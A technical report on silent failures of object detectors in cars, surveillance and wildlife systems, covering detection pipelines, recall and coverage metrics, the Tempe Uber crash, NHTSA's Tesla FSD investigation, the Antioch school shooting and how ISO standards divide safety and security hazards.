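# Assuring object detectors against silent failure in safety-critical systems

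## How an object detector works and when its failure is silent

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a box around the object, a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, security systems use them to find intruders, and wildlife reserves run them on thermal and camera-trap images to find animals and poachers. The software or person using the detector's output usually works from the list rather than the image. For example, a car's planning software brakes for the people on the list, and a ranger drives out when the list contains a person.

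A detector fails silently when it leaves out an object (a miss) or boxes it under the wrong class (a relabelling), and no alarm reaches a person or system in time to respond. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) uses the term for detectors that confidently return empty results when objects are present. This report also includes wrong labels given without warning, because they can mislead a planner just as badly.

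### From image to object list

Suppose a car's front camera captures a frame 640 pixels wide and 480 tall, showing a street with five pedestrians. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes how most anchor-box detectors process such an image. These detectors start from a dense grid of preset rectangles called anchors. A neural network first turns the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that encode visual patterns at several scales. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, then treats every anchor as a candidate box, giving 163,206 candidates for an image of this size. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, adds a small network that scores each anchor for "objectness" (how likely it is to hold an object of any kind) and passes on only the 1,000 with the highest scores.

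Each candidate then goes through two more small networks. The regressor shifts and resizes the box to fit the object tightly. The classifier gives the box a score for every class it was trained to detect, plus one for "background", meaning everything else. The detector keeps a box if its score for some class exceeds the confidence threshold, which the engineer chooses. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke Detection* (2025) gives 0.5 as the common choice; Miller and colleagues used 0.3 in their experiments. A lower threshold keeps more real pedestrians, but also more false detections, such as litter bins classified as pedestrians.

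The surviving boxes still include many near-duplicates around each pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes them. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the boxes that remain. In a face-detection example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), this step cuts 60 raw detections to 2, one per face.

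The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and separate boxes have an IoU of 0. If two boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one is shifted sideways by 10 pixels, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33. NMS typically deletes a box if its IoU with a higher-scoring box is above 0.5. Two pedestrians walking side by side, with boxes of this size offset by 10 pixels, would therefore count as duplicates, and NMS would delete the box with the lower score. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) similarly argues that fixed thresholds in 3D detection don't account for crowding and occlusion, and often remove valid detections.

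Some newer detectors skip the merging step. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS, while their YOLO26 and the transformer-based family that began with DETR learn to produce one box per object directly.

In a car, the finished list goes to a tracker, which links boxes across successive frames, and then to the planner, which chooses a path. The tracker bridges short gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses and five more misses lead to a crash. But a tracker can only follow objects that the detector has already found, so it never tracks a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame.

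### Precision, recall and average precision

Suppose the detector returns five boxes labelled "person" for the street image. Four fit pedestrians A to D, and the fifth is on a litter bin. NMS removed the box for pedestrian E, who is walking close beside A. By the usual convention, which Miller and colleagues also follow, a box counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object not already matched to an earlier box.

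Recall is the share of objects present that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Going down the list from the most confident box to the least gives a running value for each:

| Confidence | Box sits on | Recall so far | Precision so far | Added to average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | pedestrian A | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | pedestrian B | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
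| 0.80 | litter bin | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.60 | pedestrian C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.35 | pedestrian D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The last column uses the formula for average precision (AP) that Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give. Each step down the list adds the gain in recall times the precision at that point:

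AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

AP for the five pedestrians is 0.71. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, has 80 classes, so the person class counts for one eightieth of the score. COCO's main score also averages over increasingly strict IoU requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95, so even good scores look low. The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100.

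For safety, the problem with mAP is that it gives credit for detections the vehicle never receives. With the threshold at 0.5, the car doesn't receive pedestrian D's box, and recall on this image is 3 out of 5, yet D contributes 0.16 to the average precision. *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (2026) explains that evaluators normally lower the confidence threshold when they compute COCO scores, to keep the low-confidence boxes. A vehicle runs at one threshold, where recall can be much worse than mAP suggests. Zimmermann and colleagues found that at a threshold of 0.5, the large version of YOLOv8, a widely used detector, detected 64.3% of the people in COCO's validation images. A detector can therefore have a respectable mAP and still miss about a third of the people in the images. COCO includes many people who are tiny or half hidden, so this figure doesn't estimate how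 often a car would miss someone stepping off the kerb.

Average precision also gives every object the same weight, so, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi point out, a car on a collision course counts the same as one driving away. When they weighted objects by how dangerous they were and re-ranked nine detectors on a driving dataset, in several settings the detector that usually ranks first was no longer the best choice. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests recall as a more useful measure, since a missed object probably harms safety more than a spurious one. That seems right as a starting point, but a detector can score very well on recall by putting boxes everywhere, which would make the car brake needlessly.

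### Where an object drops out of the list

Miller and colleagues traced each lost object back to the step that lost it. On COCO, with the threshold at 0.3, Faster R-CNN failed to detect 28.8% of all objects and RetinaNet 32.7%. (They count a wrong label as a failure to detect.) The losses divide up as follows:

| Step | What goes wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate boxes | No candidate fits the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
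| Box refinement | The regressor moves a good box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Class scores | No fitting box scores above the threshold for any class | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Class scores | A fitting box gets the wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Merging | A badly placed box with a higher score deletes the good one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Most misses happen at the class scores, where the detector has a box in the right place but classifies its contents as background. This depends partly on the confidence threshold. A pedestrian who scores 0.25 is detected at a threshold of 0.2 but treated as background at 0.3.

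These shares don't carry over from one setting to another. On images that a humanoid robot recorded while a person turned objects around in front of it, wrong labels were the main problem, and their share was 44 to 55 percentage points higher than on COCO. On images from robots searching underground tunnels, between 82.8% and 94.6% of the losses were objects scored as background. So a team that studies its detector's errors on a benchmark may well fix the wrong step. The analysis also covers only two older anchor-box designs, and Miller and colleagues leave other architectures to future work. A detector without NMS can still miss a person by scoring them too low, even though it has no merging step at which to lose them.

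None of this is visible from outside the detector. The planner receives a list of detected objects, and that list is the same whether the detector missed a pedestrian or no pedestrian was there. Only boxes have confidence scores, so the output has no entry meaning "probably clear" or "hard to tell". The usual metrics have the same gap. Ceccarelli and Montecchi note that evaluators do not count true negatives, because any image has infinitely many places where a box should not be.

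Detectors sometimes discard evidence of the objects they miss. Miller and colleagues found that whenever Faster R-CNN's classifier scored an object as background, the earlier objectness network had reliably picked out the region. This is one reason to think that a monitor, a component that watches the detector in use and raises an alarm, has evidence it can use.

Relabelling an object is arguably harder to notice than omitting it, because the detector's list still contains an entry for the object. A pedestrian labelled as a signpost has a box in the right place and perhaps a high score, but a planner that treats signposts as stationary won't allow for the pedestrian stepping into the road.

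### Announced in time, too late or never

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines the fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Automating Fault Detection Time Interval in Automotive Functional Safety Using HIL Simulation* (2025) divides the time needed to handle a fault into detection time and reaction time. The alarm is in time if their sum fits within the interval. The standard addresses electrical and electronic faults, and an object detector can miss a pedestrian without any such fault, but the miss must still be detected and handled before a hazardous event can occur.

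*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023) describes an automatic parking system in which the detector's failures were flagged in time and so were not silent. The system's developers placed objects in the scene that were absent from the detector's training data, such as animals, and the detector usually failed to recognise them. A separate monitor compared the detector's output with estimates of depth and motion, raised the risk level, and signalled another component to stop the car.

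An alarm that comes too late helps the system no more than no alarm, although it looks better in a log. In the stopped-car case, a warning at the fourth missed frame leaves ten frames before the crash, and a warning at the fifteenth leaves none. When a person has to respond, their reaction time can use up the whole interval. If a ranger reads an intruder alert the next morning, it is too late however fast the software was. The cutoff for a timely alarm is also less firm than the definition suggests. Jones and colleagues write that current practice sets the start of the hazardous event by subjective judgement, and they propose computing it from distance, relative speed and road conditions instead. Any reported share of failures "announced in time" depends on a judgement about when the hazardous event starts.

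The system never reports the remaining failures. People find some of them after an accident or in a later review of recordings. They never find others, for example because an undetected pedestrian steps back and no accident happens.

### How many silent failures per hour

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for oil and gas plants faced this problem first, because a seized valve looks the same as a working one until it is needed. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* describes functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on such systems functioning correctly. To account for hidden failures, the general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, classifies failures by whether they are dangerous and whether anything detects them. Dangerous undetected failures are the main concern. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues,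 2010), a handbook for the Norwegian petroleum industry, calls dangerous failures "dormant" because only a test or a real emergency reveals them, unless a self-test or an attentive operator detects them first.

Coverage is the share of dangerous failures that are detected. IEC 61508 counts only failures caught by automatic self-tests. Hauge and colleagues also count failures that staff happen to notice. This wider definition suits object detectors with a person watching the screen. They exclude failures discovered only when the safety function is actually needed, because detection then comes too late.

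The rate of hazardous events follows from one multiplication. NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements*, course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give it as the probability that the safety function fails on demand times the rate of demands. For a detector, a demand is an encounter, one continuous episode in which an object that matters is in view. Adding coverage gives:

silent failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a miss per encounter × (1 − coverage)

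*Encounters per hour* depends on the place, not the detector. The same car has far more encounters outside a school than on a motorway. A pedestrian who waits at a crossing for ten seconds counts as one encounter, even though they appear in 300 frames at 30 frames per second.

*Probability of a miss per encounter* is the chance that the detector loses or relabels the object for long enough to matter. According to NTNU's notes, the simple product holds only for demands of negligible duration. Encounters last seconds, so this probability has to cover the whole encounter. A detector that misses one frame will probably miss the next, because the same person in the same dark coat against the same dark wall produces almost the same image each time. Multiplying single-frame miss probabilities therefore badly underestimates the chance of a long run of misses. For a detector that misses half of all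 frames, it gives a chance of about 1 in 16,000 for fourteen misses in a row, which would be right only if the misses were independent.

*Coverage* is the share of dangerous detector failures that a monitor or a person flags in time, so 1 − coverage is the share that stays silent. In an early study, *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) trained a second network on a traffic-sign detector's internal features to flag signs the detector had missed. With the alarm set to catch 80% of the missed signs, about nine in ten alarms were correct. Coverage would be 0.8 only if every alarm also came in time, which those figures don't measure.

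As an invented example, suppose a car has 20 encounters an hour, its detector misses 1 in every 10,000, and its monitor has a coverage of 0.8. The car then has 20 × 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.0004 silent failures per hour, or one every 2,500 hours of driving. Without the monitor, it has one every 500 hours.

An hourly failure rate can make a system look safer than it is if the system rarely has anything to detect. If one intruder a year approaches a remote fence, and the camera there misses 30% of intruders and has no monitor, the rate is only about 0.00003 silent failures per hour. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, addresses this by giving the likelihood of failure as a probability per demand for functions that act no more than once a year.

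The formula counts silent failures, not injuries. How perception errors translate into harm for the whole system is an unsolved problem, according to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024).

### The same output from three causes

Suppose pedestrian D, the distant one, drops off the list altogether. There are three quite different explanations.

The model may have reached its limit. Small and half-hidden objects are the ones that detectors miss most, and sometimes the reason lies in the training procedure. Jocher and colleagues describe a rule in earlier YOLO detectors under which objects smaller than the spacing of the detector's grid could get no positive examples in training, so the smallest objects taught the model nothing. (YOLO26 changes the rule.)

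Another possible cause is degraded sensing, from mud on the lens, low sun, heavy rain or a thermal camera drifting out of calibration. In that case, the model might have found D if the image had been clean.

Someone may also have caused the failure deliberately. D may be wearing an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that causes errors even in a model that nobody has tampered with. Or the model may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a chosen object in the scene triggers.

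The list is identical in all three cases, so finding the cause requires other evidence, such as the raw image, the training data or the model itself. The remedies also have little in common, since cleaning the lens, for example, does not remove a backdoor.

Hauge and colleagues separate random hardware failures, which come from wear, from systematic failures, which have a particular cause, such as a design error, and recur until someone removes it. A model's blind spot is systematic, since the same image put through the same model gives the same miss. IEC 61508 requires numbers only for random hardware failures and treats systematic ones qualitatively. Hauge and colleagues object that systematic failures can be the dominant contributor, and that leaving them out produces reliability claims at least ten times better than what plants observe in operation. The objection is stronger for a detector,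 because almost all the failures of interest are systematic.

Their handbook also has a category that fits backdoors, the "test independent failure", which no routine test reveals. Their example is a gas detector that technicians check by feeding test gas through a special port. The check passes even if the main port is blocked. Similarly, a backdoored model passes a test set that lacks the trigger object. The formula also fits attacks poorly, because an attacker picks the encounter, and a miss probability averaged over ordinary traffic doesn't measure the chance of a miss in that encounter.

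Assurance means showing, by argument and evidence that others can check, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. NTNU's notes order the functional-safety lifecycle as analysis, implementation and operation, with verification running alongside. For a detector, the team first identifies which failures could lead to harm and which an attacker might want to cause, and uses them to set a required miss rate. Testers then measure the detector against that requirement and inspect the data and the model for tampering. Next, the team adds a monitor, independent sensors, and a plan for what the vehicle or the ranger does when an alarm sounds. Finally, the team assembles the safety case, a structured argument backed by all of this evidence, which it must reopen whenever the model, the camera or the setting changes.

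## Documented failures in vehicles, surveillance and conservation

The public record of silent failures is thin and uneven. For one fatal crash, investigators published the labels that the car's software gave a pedestrian from moment to moment. For the other cases, the evidence is a regulator's summary, a few statements to the press or a field trial, which support much weaker conclusions.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian under changing labels

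At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an automated driving system on the SUV, with a human operator in the driver's seat. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

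The system combined cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The software predicted where an object would go from its tracking history, meaning the places where the system had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on its label. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. Objects labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software treated them as standing still.

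The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and from then on its output changed as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other several times | switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
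| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, directly in its way |

Each time the software relabelled the pedestrian, it was left with a single position and no direction of travel, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted longer, the software combined her recent positions with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in that lane, and predicted that she would travel alongside the SUV. She was walking across its path the whole time. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her as a stationary object, but by 1.2 seconds she had moved too far for that plan to work.

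A steady "pedestrian" label might have led to a better prediction. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but it could use their measured speed to predict a crossing as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. It never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers.

Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, an SUV travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) needs roughly 42 metres to stop. At constant speed it would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking at least that long before impact. If the software had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, the SUV would have had just enough time to stop, ignoring any processing delay.

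The operator needed a warning as soon as the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, but she got none. The software began "action suppression", a one-second pause in which it held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake or swerve violently. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision. In that situation, the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown rather than hard braking to soften the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

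The failure was silent by this report's definition, because nobody can respond to an alert in 0.2 seconds. The system's self-checks also reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The design relied on the operator to notice the software's errors, but she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her last glance down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds, almost exactly the period in which the labels were changing. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid it or lessen the impact. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The relabelling therefore doesn't explain the death on its own, but it left a distracted operator as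 the only remaining protection.

The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, but these shut off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because both companies feared that the two radars would interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation used perfect sensors.

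After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can't prevent a collision. It also made Volvo's safety systems available while its own system was driving. Before the crash, Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Even many uneventful trips are weak evidence that a system can handle a situation that rarely occurs on them.

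### Tesla's warning for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. It detects other vehicles and pedestrians using cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating whether this system works.

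NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024, after four reported crashes. It closed that stage on 18 March 2026 with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), and the same day opened a deeper engineering analysis, EA26002, with a second summary under the same title. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million.

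The investigation concerns nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the person who died was a pedestrian hit by a 2021 Model Y. In Tesla's responses, the regulator found further crashes in which FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The drivers needed a warning about visibility early enough to take over.

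NHTSA presents two observations as the result of its review. In the crashes it examined, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes, FSD lost or never detected the vehicle ahead. NHTSA's broader claim, that the monitor fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers appropriately, is still only a concern, and it covers both the original monitor and Tesla's updated version. NHTSA has not ruled that the cars are defective, and its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still refers to an "alleged defect".

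Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to the regulator. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

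The updated monitor's coverage could be much higher than a third, or lower. The figure of three out of nine comes from a list of crashes, which leaves out every drive on which a warning worked and the driver took over, and every failure that ended harmlessly because the road happened to be clear.

The list may not include every relevant crash. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. None of the nine crashes came from complaints to NHTSA's defects office. Two came from Tesla, and the rest from mandatory crash reports or the press. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) also lists no complaints for the new stage. The absence of complaints is roughly what one would expect of a silent failure, since a driver who never learns that the cameras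 were impaired has no reason to report it.

A monitor can also detect a problem and still fail to get the driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In its July letter, NHTSA asked why, and what testing Tesla had done on drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. Finally, NHTSA asked about changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes increased missed detections.

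The regulator thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they needed to intervene. Tesla's marketing may have contributed to this. In its letter, the regulator asks Tesla whether certain public statements are accurate, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It also asks for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

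Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but on 6 August NHTSA agreed to later dates for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The public may not learn much from the answers, because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were either fully redacted or requests by Tesla for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

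The investigation appears to be still open. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a Tesla hit a California patrol car on 13 October, describes the investigation in the present tense. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active in that crash, so it shouldn't be added to the nine. On 21 November Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD, which it says handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). That claim is about how well the car drives, while the regulator is asking whether the car warns the driver when its cameras can't see. According to the release notes, driver monitoring will work better with hats and sunglasses but will be less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles.

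### The gun at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded another student and then killed himself. The school's security cameras fed Omnilert gun-detection software, which is meant to raise an alert when a firearm comes into view, but it raised no alert for his pistol. School staff and police relied for early warning on both the system and people who could see or hear the attack.

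A school district spokesman told reporters that the gunman was too far from the cameras for the software to get an accurate reading. The chief executive of Omnilert, the vendor, said that the gun was not visible to the cameras and that the software had not failed to recognise a weapon.

If a camera recorded the gun as a small cluster of pixels, the detector missed it and a better model or a sharper camera might have found it, but if no camera recorded it, only more cameras or different positions would have helped. Both explanations come from press statements by organisations with a stake in the answer, and neither came with footage or logs that outsiders could check.

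The district also said the software later raised an alarm for the guns of police officers responding to the shooting. The system was therefore running and could detect some guns, but one detection is not enough to estimate how often it misses them. The failure to detect the shooter's gun is well documented, but it is unclear whether an alert would have changed the outcome, because the shooting lasted only seconds.

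### Missed animals

Most wildlife detectors work under less time pressure. MegaDetector, a widely used open-source model, finds animals, people and vehicles in images from camera traps, which take a picture when something moves in front of them. Ecologists mainly use it to filter out empty images, often weeks after the camera took them. If it misses an animal, they lose a data point, but no alert depends on the result. A miss is more serious if a reserve uses the model to send live alerts about intruders.

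MegaDetector's performance depends heavily on the site, so no single miss rate describes it. As in street scenes, small or distant objects are the easiest to miss, and at night an animal beyond the reach of the camera's infrared flash may barely stand out from the background. Its developers therefore advise new users to try it on their own images first. Even a careful test cannot count animals that fail to set off the motion sensor, because there are no images of them.

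Wind farms provide better figures for live alerts. IdentiFlight is a camera system that looks for approaching eagles and signals turbines to slow down before the birds reach the blades. *Automated Monitoring for Birds in Flight* (McClure, Martinson and Allison, 2018) compared it with human observers at a wind farm in Wyoming. The system detected 96% of the bird flights that the observers saw. The researchers also checked its photographs and found that it had labelled 9 of 149 eagles as other birds (6%) and 287 of 1,013 other birds as eagles (28%). If the 96% also holds for eagles, the system would miss or mislabel roughly one eagle in ten. No person has to respond to the signal, but the system sends no signal for an eagle it has labelled as another bird.

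Researchers disagree about whether the system saves eagles. McClure and colleagues reported in 2021 that the eagle death rate at the site had fallen by 82% relative to a nearby wind farm without the system. Huso and Dalthorp reanalysed the data in 2023 and found little evidence of a reduction. Eagle deaths are rare, so even several years of carcass counts leave a lot of uncertainty. A carcass also doesn't show whether the cameras missed the bird or the turbine slowed too late.

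Reports on detecting elephants and poachers mostly describe successes. At Madukkarai in southern India, forest officials use cameras and detection software beside a railway line where trains had killed elephants. They have reported many safe crossings and no deaths since the system started in 2024. That is encouraging, but an elephant the software misses will usually cross safely anyway, because most of the time no train is coming. Anti-poaching projects similarly tend to report arrests, which don't show how many poachers walked past the cameras undetected.

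No published investigation appears to trace the death of an animal or a person to a silent miss by a wildlife detector. This is only weak evidence that such deaths don't happen. A ranger who finds a dead rhino may be unable to tell whether the poachers passed a camera, and few reserves could carry out an investigation like the one in Tempe.

### What the cases share and how they differ

In both vehicle cases, a person was supposed to catch the detector's failures but had little reason to expect any. The Tempe operator had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Tesla advertised its product to drivers for almost any conditions. A detector that works nearly all the time makes its human backup less attentive, so the two are not independent. The wind farm system doesn't rely on an alert operator, and no one is there to notice when an eagle is relabelled.

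Fear of false alarms also shaped how the systems behaved. It led Uber to delay braking by one second. IdentiFlight, as tested in Wyoming, accepted many false alarms because slowing a turbine for the wrong bird loses only a little electricity. A car maker can't simply copy that choice, because unnecessary hard braking can cause a crash. Tesla's reason for making its alert less prominent is not yet known.

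These failures differ mainly in where they began. In Tempe, the system detected the woman continuously but lost information it needed because of how the software handled label changes. It would have scored perfectly on a test that checked only whether it had found an object in the right place. In the Tesla crashes, the problem under investigation starts with impaired camera images and a monitor that didn't detect the impairment in time. At Antioch, the gun may never have been in view. A more accurate detector would probably have helped in Tempe, might not have helped in glare or dust, and could not have detected a gun outside the cameras' view.

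None of these cases shows any sign that someone tampered with a model or tried to deceive it. This conclusion is fairly secure for Tempe, because the logs and the software design explain what happened. For Antioch, the public evidence is too limited to establish the cause of the failure.

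## Deciding which failures are safety hazards and which are security threats

A team building a detector has to anticipate how it could fail. The work is usually split between safety engineers, who look for ways the system could fail by accident, and security engineers, who look for ways someone could make it fail. The international standards for road vehicles divide the subject further, and a missed pedestrian can fall under any of them, depending on the cause.

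### What each standard covers

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) limits the scope of ISO 26262 to hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. For example, a memory chip might corrupt part of an image, or a software bug might drop an entry from the object list. The part on hazard analysis, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well the system works when nothing is broken. A detector that runs as designed but misses one pedestrian in a thousand has not malfunctioned in this sense.

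ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", which are shortcomings in the specification or performance of a system that has no fault. It therefore applies to a detector that misses an object even though nothing in it is broken. Engineers call the subject SOTIF, after the standard's title. An insufficiency becomes dangerous under a triggering condition, such as low sun. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention.

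ISO keeps ISO 26262 separate from ISO 21448 because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals only with departures from it. ISO acknowledges that ISO 26262 could also be read as covering a model's blind spot, which is a systematic failure under the IEC 61508 classification. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

Security threats fall under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which bases risk on attack feasibility (how easily someone could carry out the attack) and impact. Engineers list the damage an attack could do to a road user, the threats that could lead to it, and the steps an attacker would have to take. The standard doesn't prescribe any particular technology.

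UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes security a condition of approval for new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. It requires the manufacturer to carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, manage risks from suppliers, detect and prevent attacks, and provide data for investigating them. Manufacturers must consider the threats listed in an annex and any other relevant risk. The annex's list of possible attack impacts begins with "Safe operation of vehicle affected".

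ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the newest of the five. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, with guidance on training data, safety requirements for the model, testing, and checks after release. It leaves hazard analysis to those two older standards. ISO gives its scope as faulty outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components, and doesn't mention attacks.

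These boundaries may move. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

### One missed pedestrian, several teams

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking hits a pedestrian at night, and the log shows no box for her in any frame. There are at least five possible explanations:

| Why the detector missed her | Where it belongs | How a team could overlook it |
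|---|---|---|
| A hardware fault corrupted part of the image | ISO 26262 | The fault came and went without leaving an error code |
| The training images showed few people in dark coats | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Engineers find no malfunction and close the case |
| Oncoming headlights dazzled the camera | ISO 21448 | The team expects the driver to cope with glare |
| The supplier's model contained a backdoor | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN R155 | Security staff check the software but not the training images |
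| Her bag carried an adversarial patch | Probably ISO/SAE 21434 and UN R155 | Nobody broke into the car, so it doesn't look like hacking |

In principle, every cause of a hazardous event falls under at least one standard. A table in ISO 21448 assigns attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, and effects of the car's surroundings, including other road users and the weather, to ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and several others.

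The patch on the bag fits both descriptions. A SOTIF engineer can reasonably call it an attack and leave it out of the safety analysis. A security engineer used to protecting networks and software updates can reasonably reply that nobody touched the car's electronics. UNECE defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a printed bag isn't obviously a cyber threat. ISO/SAE 21434 supports a wider reading, because it defines a weakness as any defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A model's sensitivity to a printed pattern meets both definitions. The wider reading seems better, but a company needs to write it down, because otherwise each team can assume that the other is responsible.

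A backdoor is easy to overlook because it enters during training, often at a supplier and long before the car exists. ISO/SAE 21434 excludes back-end servers from its scope, and arguably also the computers that train a model, although it does require customers and suppliers to agree who does which security work. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on data that includes safety analysis of datasets, but a data team looking for insufficiencies, such as kinds of pedestrian missing from the images, may never check for images that someone planted.

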